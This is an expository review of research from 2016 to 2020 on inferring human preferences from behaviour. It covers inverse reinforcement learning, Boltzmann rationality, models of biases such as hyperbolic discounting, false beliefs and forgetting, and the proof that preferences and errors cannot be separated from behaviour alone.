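# Misspecified human models and learned biases in value learning, 2016 to 2020

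## Why does learning what people want require a model of their mistakes?

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what people want, mostly from what they do, so that a machine can act on it. But actions are only indirect evidence of wants. Someone who misses a train may have wanted to stay at home or may have misread the timetable, and an observer who sees only the missed train can't tell which. Any method for inferring wants from actions therefore needs a model of how wants lead to actions, including the mistakes people make, and the model in common use is crude. Between 2016 and 2020, several researchers tried to improve on it. Some wrote known biases into the model, some tried to have a machine learn the biases from data, and others proved that preferences and errors can't be distinguished from behaviour alone.

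### From actions to rewards

Most of this work uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. A reward function gives each state or action a number to represent what the agent wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the numbers and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out early IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a goal that would make it behave well in a particular domain.

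At each moment the world is in some state s, and the agent takes an action a. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the action leads to state s′. For a car, the state might be its position and heading, the actions are the signals to the wheel and brake, and T describes how the car responds. A policy specifies what the agent does, or with what probability, in each state. Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. In an IRL problem, the states, actions, transitions and a record of what the agent did are known, and the reward function R has to be inferred.

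One record rarely points to one reward function. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drew a world of four states in which a high reward at any one of three of them would account for the agent's moves. They therefore asked for a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. The learner starts with a prior P(R) and updates it on each recorded action:

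P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Each factor after the prior is the probability that the person would have taken that action if R were what they wanted. Nothing in the record supplies those probabilities. They come from the human model, the learner's assumption about the process that turns a person's reward function into a policy. (The literature calls that process the planner, and it includes every bias and error.)

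Perfect rationality is the simplest human model, but it is too brittle to use, because a single slip would have probability zero under the true reward function and would rule it out for good. The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum running over all available actions b

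The noise parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their choices approach perfection. If β = 2 and two options are worth 1 and 0, the exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, so the person picks the better option with probability 7.39/8.39, or about 88% of the time. If the better option is worth 3 instead of 1, the probability rises to 99.8%, so worse mistakes are rarer. IRL does this calculation in reverse, inferring values from choices. A learner that assumes β = 2 and sees someone choose tea over coffee 88 times in 100 will conclude that tea is worth 1 more than coffee to that person.

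There are respectable arguments for the formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it as the model that assumes least about a person who settles for a "good enough" expected reward. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives it from axioms. The central axiom is that the relative odds of two actions should not depend on which other actions are available. That axiom fails when some options are near-duplicates, and Pitis uses it to prescribe how a designed agent should choose, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way. Ramachandran and Amir's experiments are not evidence of this either. Their method recovered rewards better than Ng and Russell's in random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, but it was tested on simulated agents, one that had learned a near-optimal policy and one that planned almost to the horizon.

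The formula is still the default. It underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically hold β fixed in RLHF, which treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform noise.

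### Noise, bias and the wrong model

Random errors in a person's choices are harmless in the long run because they are independent and favor no particular direction, so they average out as the record grows. A systematic bias is a departure from rational choice that recurs in the same direction, so it does not average out. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that if a bias keeps a person from choosing an option they prefer, a learner that treats errors as random may conclude that they never preferred it.

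For any β above zero, the Boltzmann formula predicts that people choose the better of two options more than half the time. The model therefore cannot represent a bias that leads most people to the worse option, and will infer that the worse option is the better one. Horter and colleagues cite the Linda problem, devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read a description of a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model fitted to such answers with a fixed β will score the wrong answer above the correct one, and recruiting more annotators will only strengthen the evidence for that ranking.

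Misspecification is a different problem from uncertainty. An uncertain learner has the truth among its candidates but too little data to identify it. Its probabilities stay spread over several reward functions, which is a usable warning, and the right additional observations will narrow them. A model is misspecified when the true process is not among the possibilities it allows. Bayes' rule then distributes all of the probability among wrong candidates, and more data concentrates it on whichever fit best. The learner can become very confident with nothing in the calculation to show that anything is wrong.

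The standard models of human behaviour are all misspecified. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, points out that the real relation between preference and behaviour is far more complex than perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality or a close relative of it. How much this matters depends on how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model's errors grow, and the later *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in that reward. One can detect a bad human model by giving people a task whose reward is already known and checking whether the model predicts what they do. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if Boltzmann rationality fails this test, there is no hope of using it to recover the right reward from behaviour alone.

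### The easy goal inference problem

More data and computing power may not be enough to learn what people want. In 2015 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed a thought experiment in which the learner has unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants." Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem and judged it wide open.

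An amateur chess player who always falls for the same trap and loses a knight might want to win and overlook the trap, or might like losing knights. A table of the player's moves would show the losing move in every position where the trap can arise, but it would not show whether that move was a mistake. Both explanations fit the table exactly. The same is true of behaviour in general, where many pairings of a reward function with a planner produce the same policy, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes in summarising an earlier proof.

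The difference between the two readings matters when a machine has to act. If a machine predicts the player perfectly and plays as they would, it will fall into the same trap. That is good enough for many purposes, because if the aim is to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is better. But Christiano was concerned with systems that should make better decisions than any available expert, and a fully accurate model of the expert only lets the machine imitate. To do better, the machine has to keep some of what the person does and discard the rest. The error model, which in Christiano's words "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," determines which parts to keep.

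Christiano was not optimistic about finding a good model of human mistakes. Error models at the time used things like random noise biased towards better actions, whereas human decisions come out of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled account of what the brain is optimising would most likely arrive at something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue on their behalf. Christiano also doubted that a full description of human imperfections would be any shorter than a full description of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning doesn't help, because it improves a model by comparing its predictions with data, and this comparison doesn't distinguish the good parts of a decision from the bad.

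These are judgements about difficulty, and Christiano allowed an exception for domains narrow enough that people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Inferring goals from behaviour can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company, because the consequences of those decisions spread well beyond any domain that is simple to model.

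### What a model can get wrong

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans took a practical approach to the problem in a 2017 essay. Russell had proposed IRL as a way for powerful AI systems to learn human values. Steinhardt and Evans thought it was promising but had some non-obvious pitfalls, which they sorted by what the learner gets wrong about the person.

The learner may be wrong about which actions were available to a person. If it treats an impossible action as available, it may infer that the person strongly valued not taking it. Even deciding what counts as an action requires a theory. Suppose an attacker strikes a pilot in the cockpit and the pilot hits back by reflex. Whether that blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on what happened in the pilot's mind beforehand, which a video would not show.

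A learner's model of a person may be wrong about what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes people have full knowledge has to explain the trip some other way, perhaps as a fondness for walking. It might also infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it enjoys resetting passwords.

The model may also be wrong about long-term plans. People do many unpleasant things for the sake of something later, but the usual sources of data show this poorly because they more often offer short glimpses of many people than long histories of one. Online records may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam the student was preparing for.

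Steinhardt and Evans worked through a numerical example. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, at a cost of 1, or waits, at no cost. Finishing earns her a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The learner knows the cost of working and has to infer R. A perfectly rational Alice would do the task on the first day if R were worth the cost, and otherwise never do it. In the example, Alice waits until the last possible day, as many people do.

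They ran two human models on her behaviour. The first assumed that Alice is optimal apart from random noise of unknown strength, the usual assumption in IRL. After six days of waiting, this model gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task, meaning that R was less than the cost of the work. If working beat waiting by 1 each day and β were 2, as in the tea example, she would have a 12% chance of waiting on any given day and about a three in a million chance of waiting six days in a row. (Their model estimated the noise as well, so these are not its actual figures.) Indifference was therefore a much more plausible explanation than six independent slips. Then on the ninth day Alice did the work, which an indifferent person would not do. Under the model, very heavy noise now best explained the whole sequence, and the estimate of R returned to roughly its value before the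 first observation.

The second model also allowed for the possibility that Alice discounts hyperbolically, giving immediate discomforts and pleasures disproportionate weight against later ones. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Steinhardt and Evans add that the gap between the two models would widen with a longer deadline. Alice is invented, and the second model did better because its designers had included the right bias. But the example does show that ordinary procrastination is enough to cause the failure, and that a system using the first model would act on a confident but wrong conclusion about her if it had to act on day six.

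Steinhardt and Evans gave a reason to doubt that checking predictions will eventually expose a wrong account of someone's values. Suppose a person spends 99 days on dull work in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys dull work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could in principle predict all 100, but only if it is right about how each task serves the goal. If it gets just two days wrong, it scores 98%, and choosing the more accurate model would then mean discarding the better account of the person. The two accounts disagree on a smaller share of days as the plan gets longer.

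Steinhardt and Evans considered the obvious objection that real behaviour is richer than this, and that details such as what a person skips or goes over twice while studying should let any model that uses them infer the goal. They thought this reasonable but not safe to rely on, because of what had happened in language modelling. Models that treated text as little more than a string predicted the next word better than models built around trees, even though linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure.

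Testing on new situations helps somewhat. If a shortcut to the goal opens up on day 50, the person will take it, and the model that attributes their behavior to a love of dull work will wrongly predict more of the same. But such tests can't settle every case. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the damage or is convinced that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well across a wide range of hypothetical circumstances. Most people would still hesitate to conclude that an assistant should offer him cigarettes, because they know things about addiction that Bob's choices don't reveal.

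To avoid modelling mistakes, several writers have suggested giving more weight to what people choose after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, on the premise that such choices are closer to their real values. A system would then need to predict only that kind of behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans regarded turning this idea into a safe and workable algorithm as an unsolved problem. The idea also still relies on a simple model of error, because it assumes that hasty choices are a poorer guide to people's values than considered ones.

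## Can known biases and false beliefs be written into the model?

If procrastination misleads a learner that expects only random errors, the obvious fix is to include procrastination in the human model. Evans and colleagues modelled two well-documented kinds of error in this way, false beliefs about the world and plans that people make and later abandon. Their program takes a short series of moves and works out which combinations of wants, beliefs and biases could have produced them.

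### Hyperbolic discounting

People usually give a reward less weight the longer they have to wait for it. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction for every day of delay. Evans and colleagues used hyperbolic discounting, which fits human choices better and multiplies the value by

1/(1 + kd)

where d is the delay and k sets how steeply the value falls. Take k = 1 and a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. The $100 keeps its full value, while the $110 is worth 110/2 = $55, so the person takes the $100. Now push both offers back by 30 days. The $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ $3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 ≈ $3.44, so the person would rather wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, the choice is again between $100 and $55, and the person switches back. Hardly anyone discounts money as steeply as this, but any k above 0.1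 gives the same reversal.

An exponential discounter never reverses in this way, because each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction, whenever that day falls. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier proofs that no other form of discounting has this consistency.

Hyperbolic discounters also behave differently depending on whether they foresee their preferences reversing. Evans and colleagues borrowed two types of agent from economics. A Naive agent plans as though its future self will weigh the options as it does now. A Sophisticated agent correctly predicts its future choices, including the bad ones.

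In the test case, an agent walks through a small grid of streets to a place to eat. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. The Naive agent sets out for the café, gets close to the doughnuts and goes in. Another branch of the shop is nearer the starting point, so this walk is a poor choice whether the agent wanted doughnuts all along or wanted the café. The Sophisticated agent has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so it takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

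As an invented example, let k = 1, with a doughnut worth 10 and a café meal worth 19. The nearer doughnut shop is 5 steps from the start, and the café is 8 steps away by the direct route or 10 by the detour. At the start, the discounted value is 10/6 ≈ 1.67 for the doughnut and 19/9 ≈ 2.11 for the café, so the Naive agent takes the direct route towards the café. At the fork in the path, the other doughnut shop is 1 step away and the café is 3. The discounted values are then 10/2 = 5 for the doughnut and 19/4 = 4.75 for the café, so the agent stops for a doughnut. The Sophisticated agent predicts that it would do the same on the direct route, so it compares the nearer shop, at 1.67, with the detour, at 19/11 ≈ 1.73, and takes the detour.

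In the formal model both types choose by the Boltzmann formula, but they apply it to discounted values:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U is the utility (another name for the reward function), s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. The Naive agent gives its future choice a delay of d + 1, as if it would still be evaluating the options from today. The Sophisticated agent gives it a delay of 0, which is the delay that will apply when it makes the choice.

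### Inferring the bias and the preference together

An agent in this model has five unknowns: its utilities, its beliefs about which places are open, its type (Naive, Sophisticated or free of discounting), its discount constant k and its noise. Evans and colleagues gave each a uniform prior over a bounded range and applied Bayes' rule to all five at once, which yields a probability for every combination. They wrote the agent as a short program, and general-purpose software infers the unknowns from the agent's choices. A researcher can add another bias by editing the program, without changing the inference method.

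When the walk ends in doughnuts, the model infers that the agent is either very noisy or Naive. If it is Naive, it must value the café more than the doughnuts, or it would not have set out that way, but not so much more that it would have walked past the doughnuts. In the invented example, the café must be worth between 15 and 20.

If the detour passes a closed noodle shop, the agent may instead have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. One walk cannot show which explanation is right, but the model links the agent's belief to its preference. If the agent was confident that the shop was open, it probably likes noodles, but if it thought the shop was closed, the walk is no evidence about noodles either way.

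Because the walker is imaginary and has no real preferences, Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgements, assuming that people are good at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. In their first experiment, 120 people each saw one of the two walks, after two earlier ones that suggested a liking for the café, and rated four explanations. The highest-rated explanation was that the walker gave in to temptation on the Naive walk and avoided it on the Sophisticated one.

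The second experiment removed the earlier walks and the assurance that the agent knew the area. Thirty-one people explained the Naive walk in their own words, and 40 explained the Sophisticated one. The model's three leading explanations matched the subjects' in each case, and false beliefs and plain preferences (such as liking the farther doughnut shop better) scored above temptation. Temptation scores low in the model because it explains the walks only for a narrow range of utilities. In the invented example, it explains the detour only if the café's utility is between about 18.3 and 20.

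In the third experiment, fifty people saw three walks by the same agent, which ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the detour, and then judged which it preferred. A Boltzmann model fitted to those frequencies values a doughnut at ln 2/β (about 0.69/β) more than a café meal, because odds of two to one mean that exp(β × difference) = 2. The model with time inconsistency instead gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and 54% of the subjects also judged that the agent preferred the café.

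The 54% is 27 of 50 people. The standard error of that share is √(0.54 × 0.46/50), or about 7 points, which Evans and colleagues report as the margin of a 95% interval. A correct 95% interval is about twice as wide, from roughly 40% to 68%, so the majority is not distinguishable from chance. The result does count against the idea that people simply tally choices, since nearly everyone would then have said doughnuts. But the closeness of 54% and 59% means little, because one is the share of people who picked the café and the other is a degree of confidence in it. The 59% also depends on the prior, and rises if the prior makes heavy noise less likely.

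The larger weakness is that all three experiments measure success by agreement with other people's guesses, and people can agree and still be wrong about someone. Evans and colleagues listed finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for further work.

Better experiments would not remove every difficulty. Skalse and Abate considered a learner with the right discount function, the right type of agent and unlimited data on the agent's behaviour in one environment. They proved that in nearly every environment where episodes have a bounded length, for any true reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy for an agent with consistent, exponential preferences. (The exception is when the two kinds of discounting happen to agree over the first step.) An assistant designed to choose as the person would without the inconsistency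 could therefore pick the wrong policy. A prior like the one Evans and colleagues used can still favour one of these reward functions, but the behaviour provides no evidence for that choice.

### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

People can also be wrong about the effects of their own actions. A driver who skids on an icy road wanted to stay on the road but misjudged how the car would respond. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, call a person's beliefs about these effects their internal dynamics. They assume that a person whose actions look poor is acting nearly optimally given these beliefs.

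A learner has to infer these beliefs from the person's choice of actions rather than from what happened afterward, because the outcome the person expected may never have occurred. Reddy and colleagues do this with inverse soft Q-learning, which fits a separate value function Qᵢ for each task i and one model T of the internal dynamics for all the tasks.

The method starts from the likelihood of the recorded actions, in which each action has the probability πᵢ(a | s) that the Boltzmann formula gives it when β = 1 and the values are Qᵢ. Maximising this likelihood alone would yield values that fit the actions but reveal nothing about beliefs. So the method also requires the values to satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

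Qᵢ(s, a) = the expected value, over next states s′ drawn from T, of Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)

where Vᵢ(s) = log Σ exp(Qᵢ(s, b)), summed over all available actions b, is the value of being in state s and γ is the discount factor. In words, an action is worth the reward the person expects from it plus the value of the place where they expect to end up. If someone keeps pressing "left" when the target is below them, Q must be high for "left", and the equation can hold only if T predicts that "left" leads somewhere good. Ordinary IRL solves the same equation with T fixed at the real dynamics and R unknown.

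Enforcing the equation exactly is hard, so the method penalises violations. If δᵢ(s, a) is the gap between the two sides, it minimises

−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

where the first sum runs over the recorded actions, the second runs over all states and actions, and ρ sets the weight of the penalty. When there are too many states to check, the method samples some of them.

All this requires tasks whose rewards are already known. Otherwise, the person pressing "left" might simply want whatever is on the left. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a world with 49 states and four actions, where a complete policy supplies 147 independent numbers, while the unknown beliefs about transitions alone can take 9,604. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm can in principle run with unknown rewards, but that it then usually becomes too difficult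 to learn the right dynamics. The survey describes a real case in which the reward is plausibly known. Professional tennis servers want to win the game, so researchers could infer what the servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances.

Knowing the rewards is still not enough to identify what a person believes their actions do. If they perform only one task, the belief that every action leads straight to the target explains their behaviour perfectly well. Reddy and colleagues therefore collect behaviour on several tasks, since one set of beliefs has to account for all of them. They also try a prior that keeps these beliefs, the person's internal dynamics, close to reality. It assumes that someone who presses a button expects the real effect of some button, perhaps a different one, so the learner only has to work out which button's effect they expect.

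They tested the method on simulated users in a 7 × 7 grid whose controls did not do what the users believed. Each square could be the target, which gave 49 tasks. The method recovered the users' beliefs more accurately with more training tasks, and more easily when the same mix-up applied everywhere than when it varied from square to square. The prior sometimes helped when the mix-up was uniform but had mixed effects when it varied.

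Reddy and colleagues then used the grid to test reward inference. Standard IRL, which assumed that the users understood their controls, failed to learn what the users wanted. The same IRL algorithm learned accurate rewards when the researchers first estimated the users' beliefs on known tasks and gave it those beliefs. An algorithm that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time beat random guessing but did much worse than the two-stage method.

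Joint estimation can work when the beliefs have only a few free parameters. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated an animal foraging at two boxes where food appears and disappears. The animal understood the structure of the task but had some of the parameters wrong. For example, it believed that food appeared in one box at a rate of 0.2 per step when the true rate was 0.15. They recovered both the mistaken parameters and the penalties the animal assigned to travelling and opening a box. In both the grid and the foraging task, the simulated agents made exactly the kind of mistake that the learner was designed to find.

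Reddy and colleagues also had twelve people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Under the fitted model, their play made sense for a slower game with weaker forces. The researchers then used the model to assist the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the system predicted where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the actual game.

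Each player completed 45 rounds with this help and 45 without, in varying order. Players landed successfully more often with help, F(1,11) = 109.58, and crashed less often, F(1,11) = 126.33, with p below 0.0001 for both. (F compares the average effect of the help with how much that effect varied between players.) They also took 84 actions a minute with help and 18 without. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with help and 2.75 without.

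These large effects show that the assistance helped the players. The researchers knew that the players wanted to land between the flags and did not try to infer it, so the evidence that the method recovers rewards comes only from simulation. Even the evidence about beliefs is indirect. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. The researchers did not compare the assistance with simply slowing the game down. They also fitted each player's model to the pooled games of earlier participants, and found that the player's own games led to the same model. They therefore identified a misconception that the players seemed to share, but did not test whether the method can tell one person's beliefs from another's.

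In the continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues used models of internal dynamics with at most seven parameters, and they say that larger models would need better ways of ruling out false explanations. They also assume that beliefs stay fixed, although people learn from their mistakes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues drop that assumption in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). They prove that a value learner can work out which action is best for a person if it knows only that the person's average loss per step, compared with acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. However, they also prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the alternatives from that knowledge alone. They do obtain such a guarantee for a person whose choices follow the Boltzmann formula and whose reward estimates converge on the truth.

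### Limits on planning and memory

Someone with accurate beliefs can still fail because good plans take too much work to find. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planners with a limited search budget. The agent looks ahead through a random number of possible states, carries out the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out. With the settings in the main tests, the budget averages about 38 states.

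In one puzzle, an agent must collect keys and unlock doors to reach one of three gems. Each key works only once, and a short-sighted agent may use its key on a door that brings it closer to a gem but leaves it stuck. The inference algorithm tracks a set of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, extends each plan only when the agent has moved beyond it, and gives more weight to the guesses that match what the agent does. It can identify the gem the agent wanted even if the agent never reaches it. A Boltzmann learner handles backtracking poorly because it treats undoing an earlier move as a fairly likely random slip.

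Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm's guesses with those of eight people on ten such runs. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. They also tested the algorithm on moves made by five people. Three-quarters of the way through a run, its top guess was right 79% of the time in the gem puzzle, which has three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a word-building puzzle with five. These are small pilots, but checking guesses against a known goal is a stronger test than comparing them with onlookers' guesses. The algorithm still needs a complete list of possible goals and a correct model of the environment, and each action in these puzzles had only one possible outcome.

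*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent that acts sensibly on what it remembers, but each memory has a probability θ of vanishing at every step. In a simulation, the agent looks at an object in one room and must then walk to the matching end of a corridor. With θ = 0, it looks once and leaves. At θ = 0.4 it stays to look several times, and at θ = 0.7 it sets off, forgets and goes back to check. A learner that assumed perfect memory might infer that the agent liked the room.

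Zhu and colleagues infer θ by tracking many possible values at once, each with its own set of guesses about what the agent currently remembers. After 100 steps, the average error in θ was 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they drew the true θ from the 11 values the learner considered, and gave the learner the maze layout and the correct rule for forgetting. They also gave it the agent's goal, so the method measures a person's forgetfulness on a task whose reward is already known. They have not yet tested it on people.

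## Can preferences be inferred with no assumption about how rational people are?

The methods above all start from a guess about the kind of mistakes people make, such as impatience, false beliefs or forgetting. A more general learner would make no such guess and would infer from behaviour both what people want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both. Christiano had already made the point informally with his example of a chess player who might have liked losing knights. Armstrong and Mindermann also examined whether favouring simple explanations would solve the problem.

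### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the planner p maps any reward function to a policy. The person's actual policy π is therefore p(R). Like Christiano, they assume that the learner already knows π completely. They also assume that it knows how the world works. A pair is compatible with π if p(R) = π, and the learner has to choose among the compatible pairs.

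Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π for every input. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

It might still make some reward functions more probable than others. But the probability of the behaviour given a reward function, which Bayes' rule needs, is an average over planners:

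P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

Calculating the likelihood of π given a reward function R requires P(p), a prior over planners. Suppose the learner tries to stay neutral by treating all planners as equally likely, and there are four possible policies and a finite list of reward functions. For any R on the list, exactly a quarter of the planners turn it into π. The likelihood is therefore 1/4 for every reward function, so observing π doesn't change the learner's beliefs about the reward.

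### Five explanations of sleeping in

Imagine a person whose alarm rings every morning. There are two states, weekday and weekend, and two actions, getting up and sleeping in. This person always sleeps in. The sensible explanation is that they want to get up for work on weekdays and sleep in at weekends. At weekends their planner picks the action with the higher reward, but on weekdays they are too tired to do what they want.

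Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, including this one:

- The indifferent planner always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function, R_π, gives 1 for doing whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is −R_π.

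They also negate both the planner and the reward in the sensible pair. For any planner p, they define −p as the planner that responds to R as p would respond to −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so a person with the opposite preferences and the opposite way of pursuing them behaves identically.

The example now includes a machine that can wake the person, and we assume that the person gets up once woken. For each explanation, the table gives the reward for getting up, then the reward for staying asleep.

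| Explanation | Weekday | Weekend | When the machine wakes the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | Weekdays only |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No reason to prefer any choice |
| Greedy planner, R_π | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Never |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Every day |
| Flipped pair | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | Weekends only |

The machine has four fixed rules to choose from, and each one is the best choice under one of these explanations.

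### How much a wrong choice can cost

Regret is the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann take their regret bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose observed reward may be faulty. A household robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower and register full reward. If any fault is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes. A value learner that does not know the human's planner is in the same position.

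The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Under R, the best policy earns M, the worst earns m, and the machine's policy earns G, so the machine's regret is M − G. Under −R, the best policy earns −m and the machine's policy earns −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. If R is the reward function with the largest M − m, that gap is the largest regret any policy can have. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under either R or −R is therefore at least half of the largest possible regret.

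Over one weekday and one weekend morning, with rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible loss in the alarm example is 4. A machine that tosses a coin each morning never has an expected loss above 2, and no other policy can guarantee a lower expected loss. A similar theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that any policy's worst-case loss is at least half of the attainable value if the set of possible reward functions is varied enough.

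This bound alone should not worry anyone much, because it treats every reward function as possible, including ones that nobody has ever had. In the reviews that NIPS 2018 published with the paper, one reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem, and recommended putting more emphasis on the paper's result about simplicity.

### Why more observation does not help

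IRL was already known to be ambiguous, but that ambiguity is milder. Some of it is harmless, since multiplying every reward by ten or adding a constant to all of them changes no choice. The rest comes from watching the agent in too few situations. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may also like square y a little. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, then it does like y.

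Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can design any environment needs very few environments to infer an agent's preferences. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, testing many pairs at once. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of environments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the experimenter needs about 20 environments.

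Similar results hold for noisy agents. A Boltzmann agent's choices in a single environment reveal only the differences in Q-values between actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that many combinations of rewards, beliefs and discount factors produce the same differences. But *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing such an agent in two suitably different environments is typically enough to determine its rewards up to a constant.

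These results all assume that the experimenter knows the planner. Without that knowledge, new environments only add states to the policy. If the person in the alarm example goes on holiday, the learner can add a "holiday" state, and the indifferent planner will also fit whatever the person does there.

Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem either. Giving feedback is also behaviour, so unless one assumes that people's answers reflect what they want, any set of answers is consistent with any reward function under some planner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) nonetheless cites Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as a reason to learn from feedback instead of demonstrations.

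### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor may well not rule out a planner that ignores every reward. This is surprising because such a planner looks contrived, and giving simpler explanations more weight usually weakens theorems of this kind.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A simplicity prior gives an object a probability proportional to 2^(−n), where n is that length in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. The length depends on the programming language, and someone could rig a language so that the sensible pair is written as "0". The theorem therefore needs a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations have short programs. These include applying a planner to a reward, flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward,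 and turning a policy into the planner that always returns it or into the reward for following it. A language is c-reasonable if turning any compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its flipped version, adds at most c bits.

Proposition 7 is that the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are each within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. For the indifferent pair, running the shortest pair's planner on its reward gives π. Building the indifferent planner from π, with zero reward, then adds at most c bits. Proposition 8 is that the sensible pair and its flipped version differ in length by at most c bits, because flipping the signs in either direction adds at most c bits.

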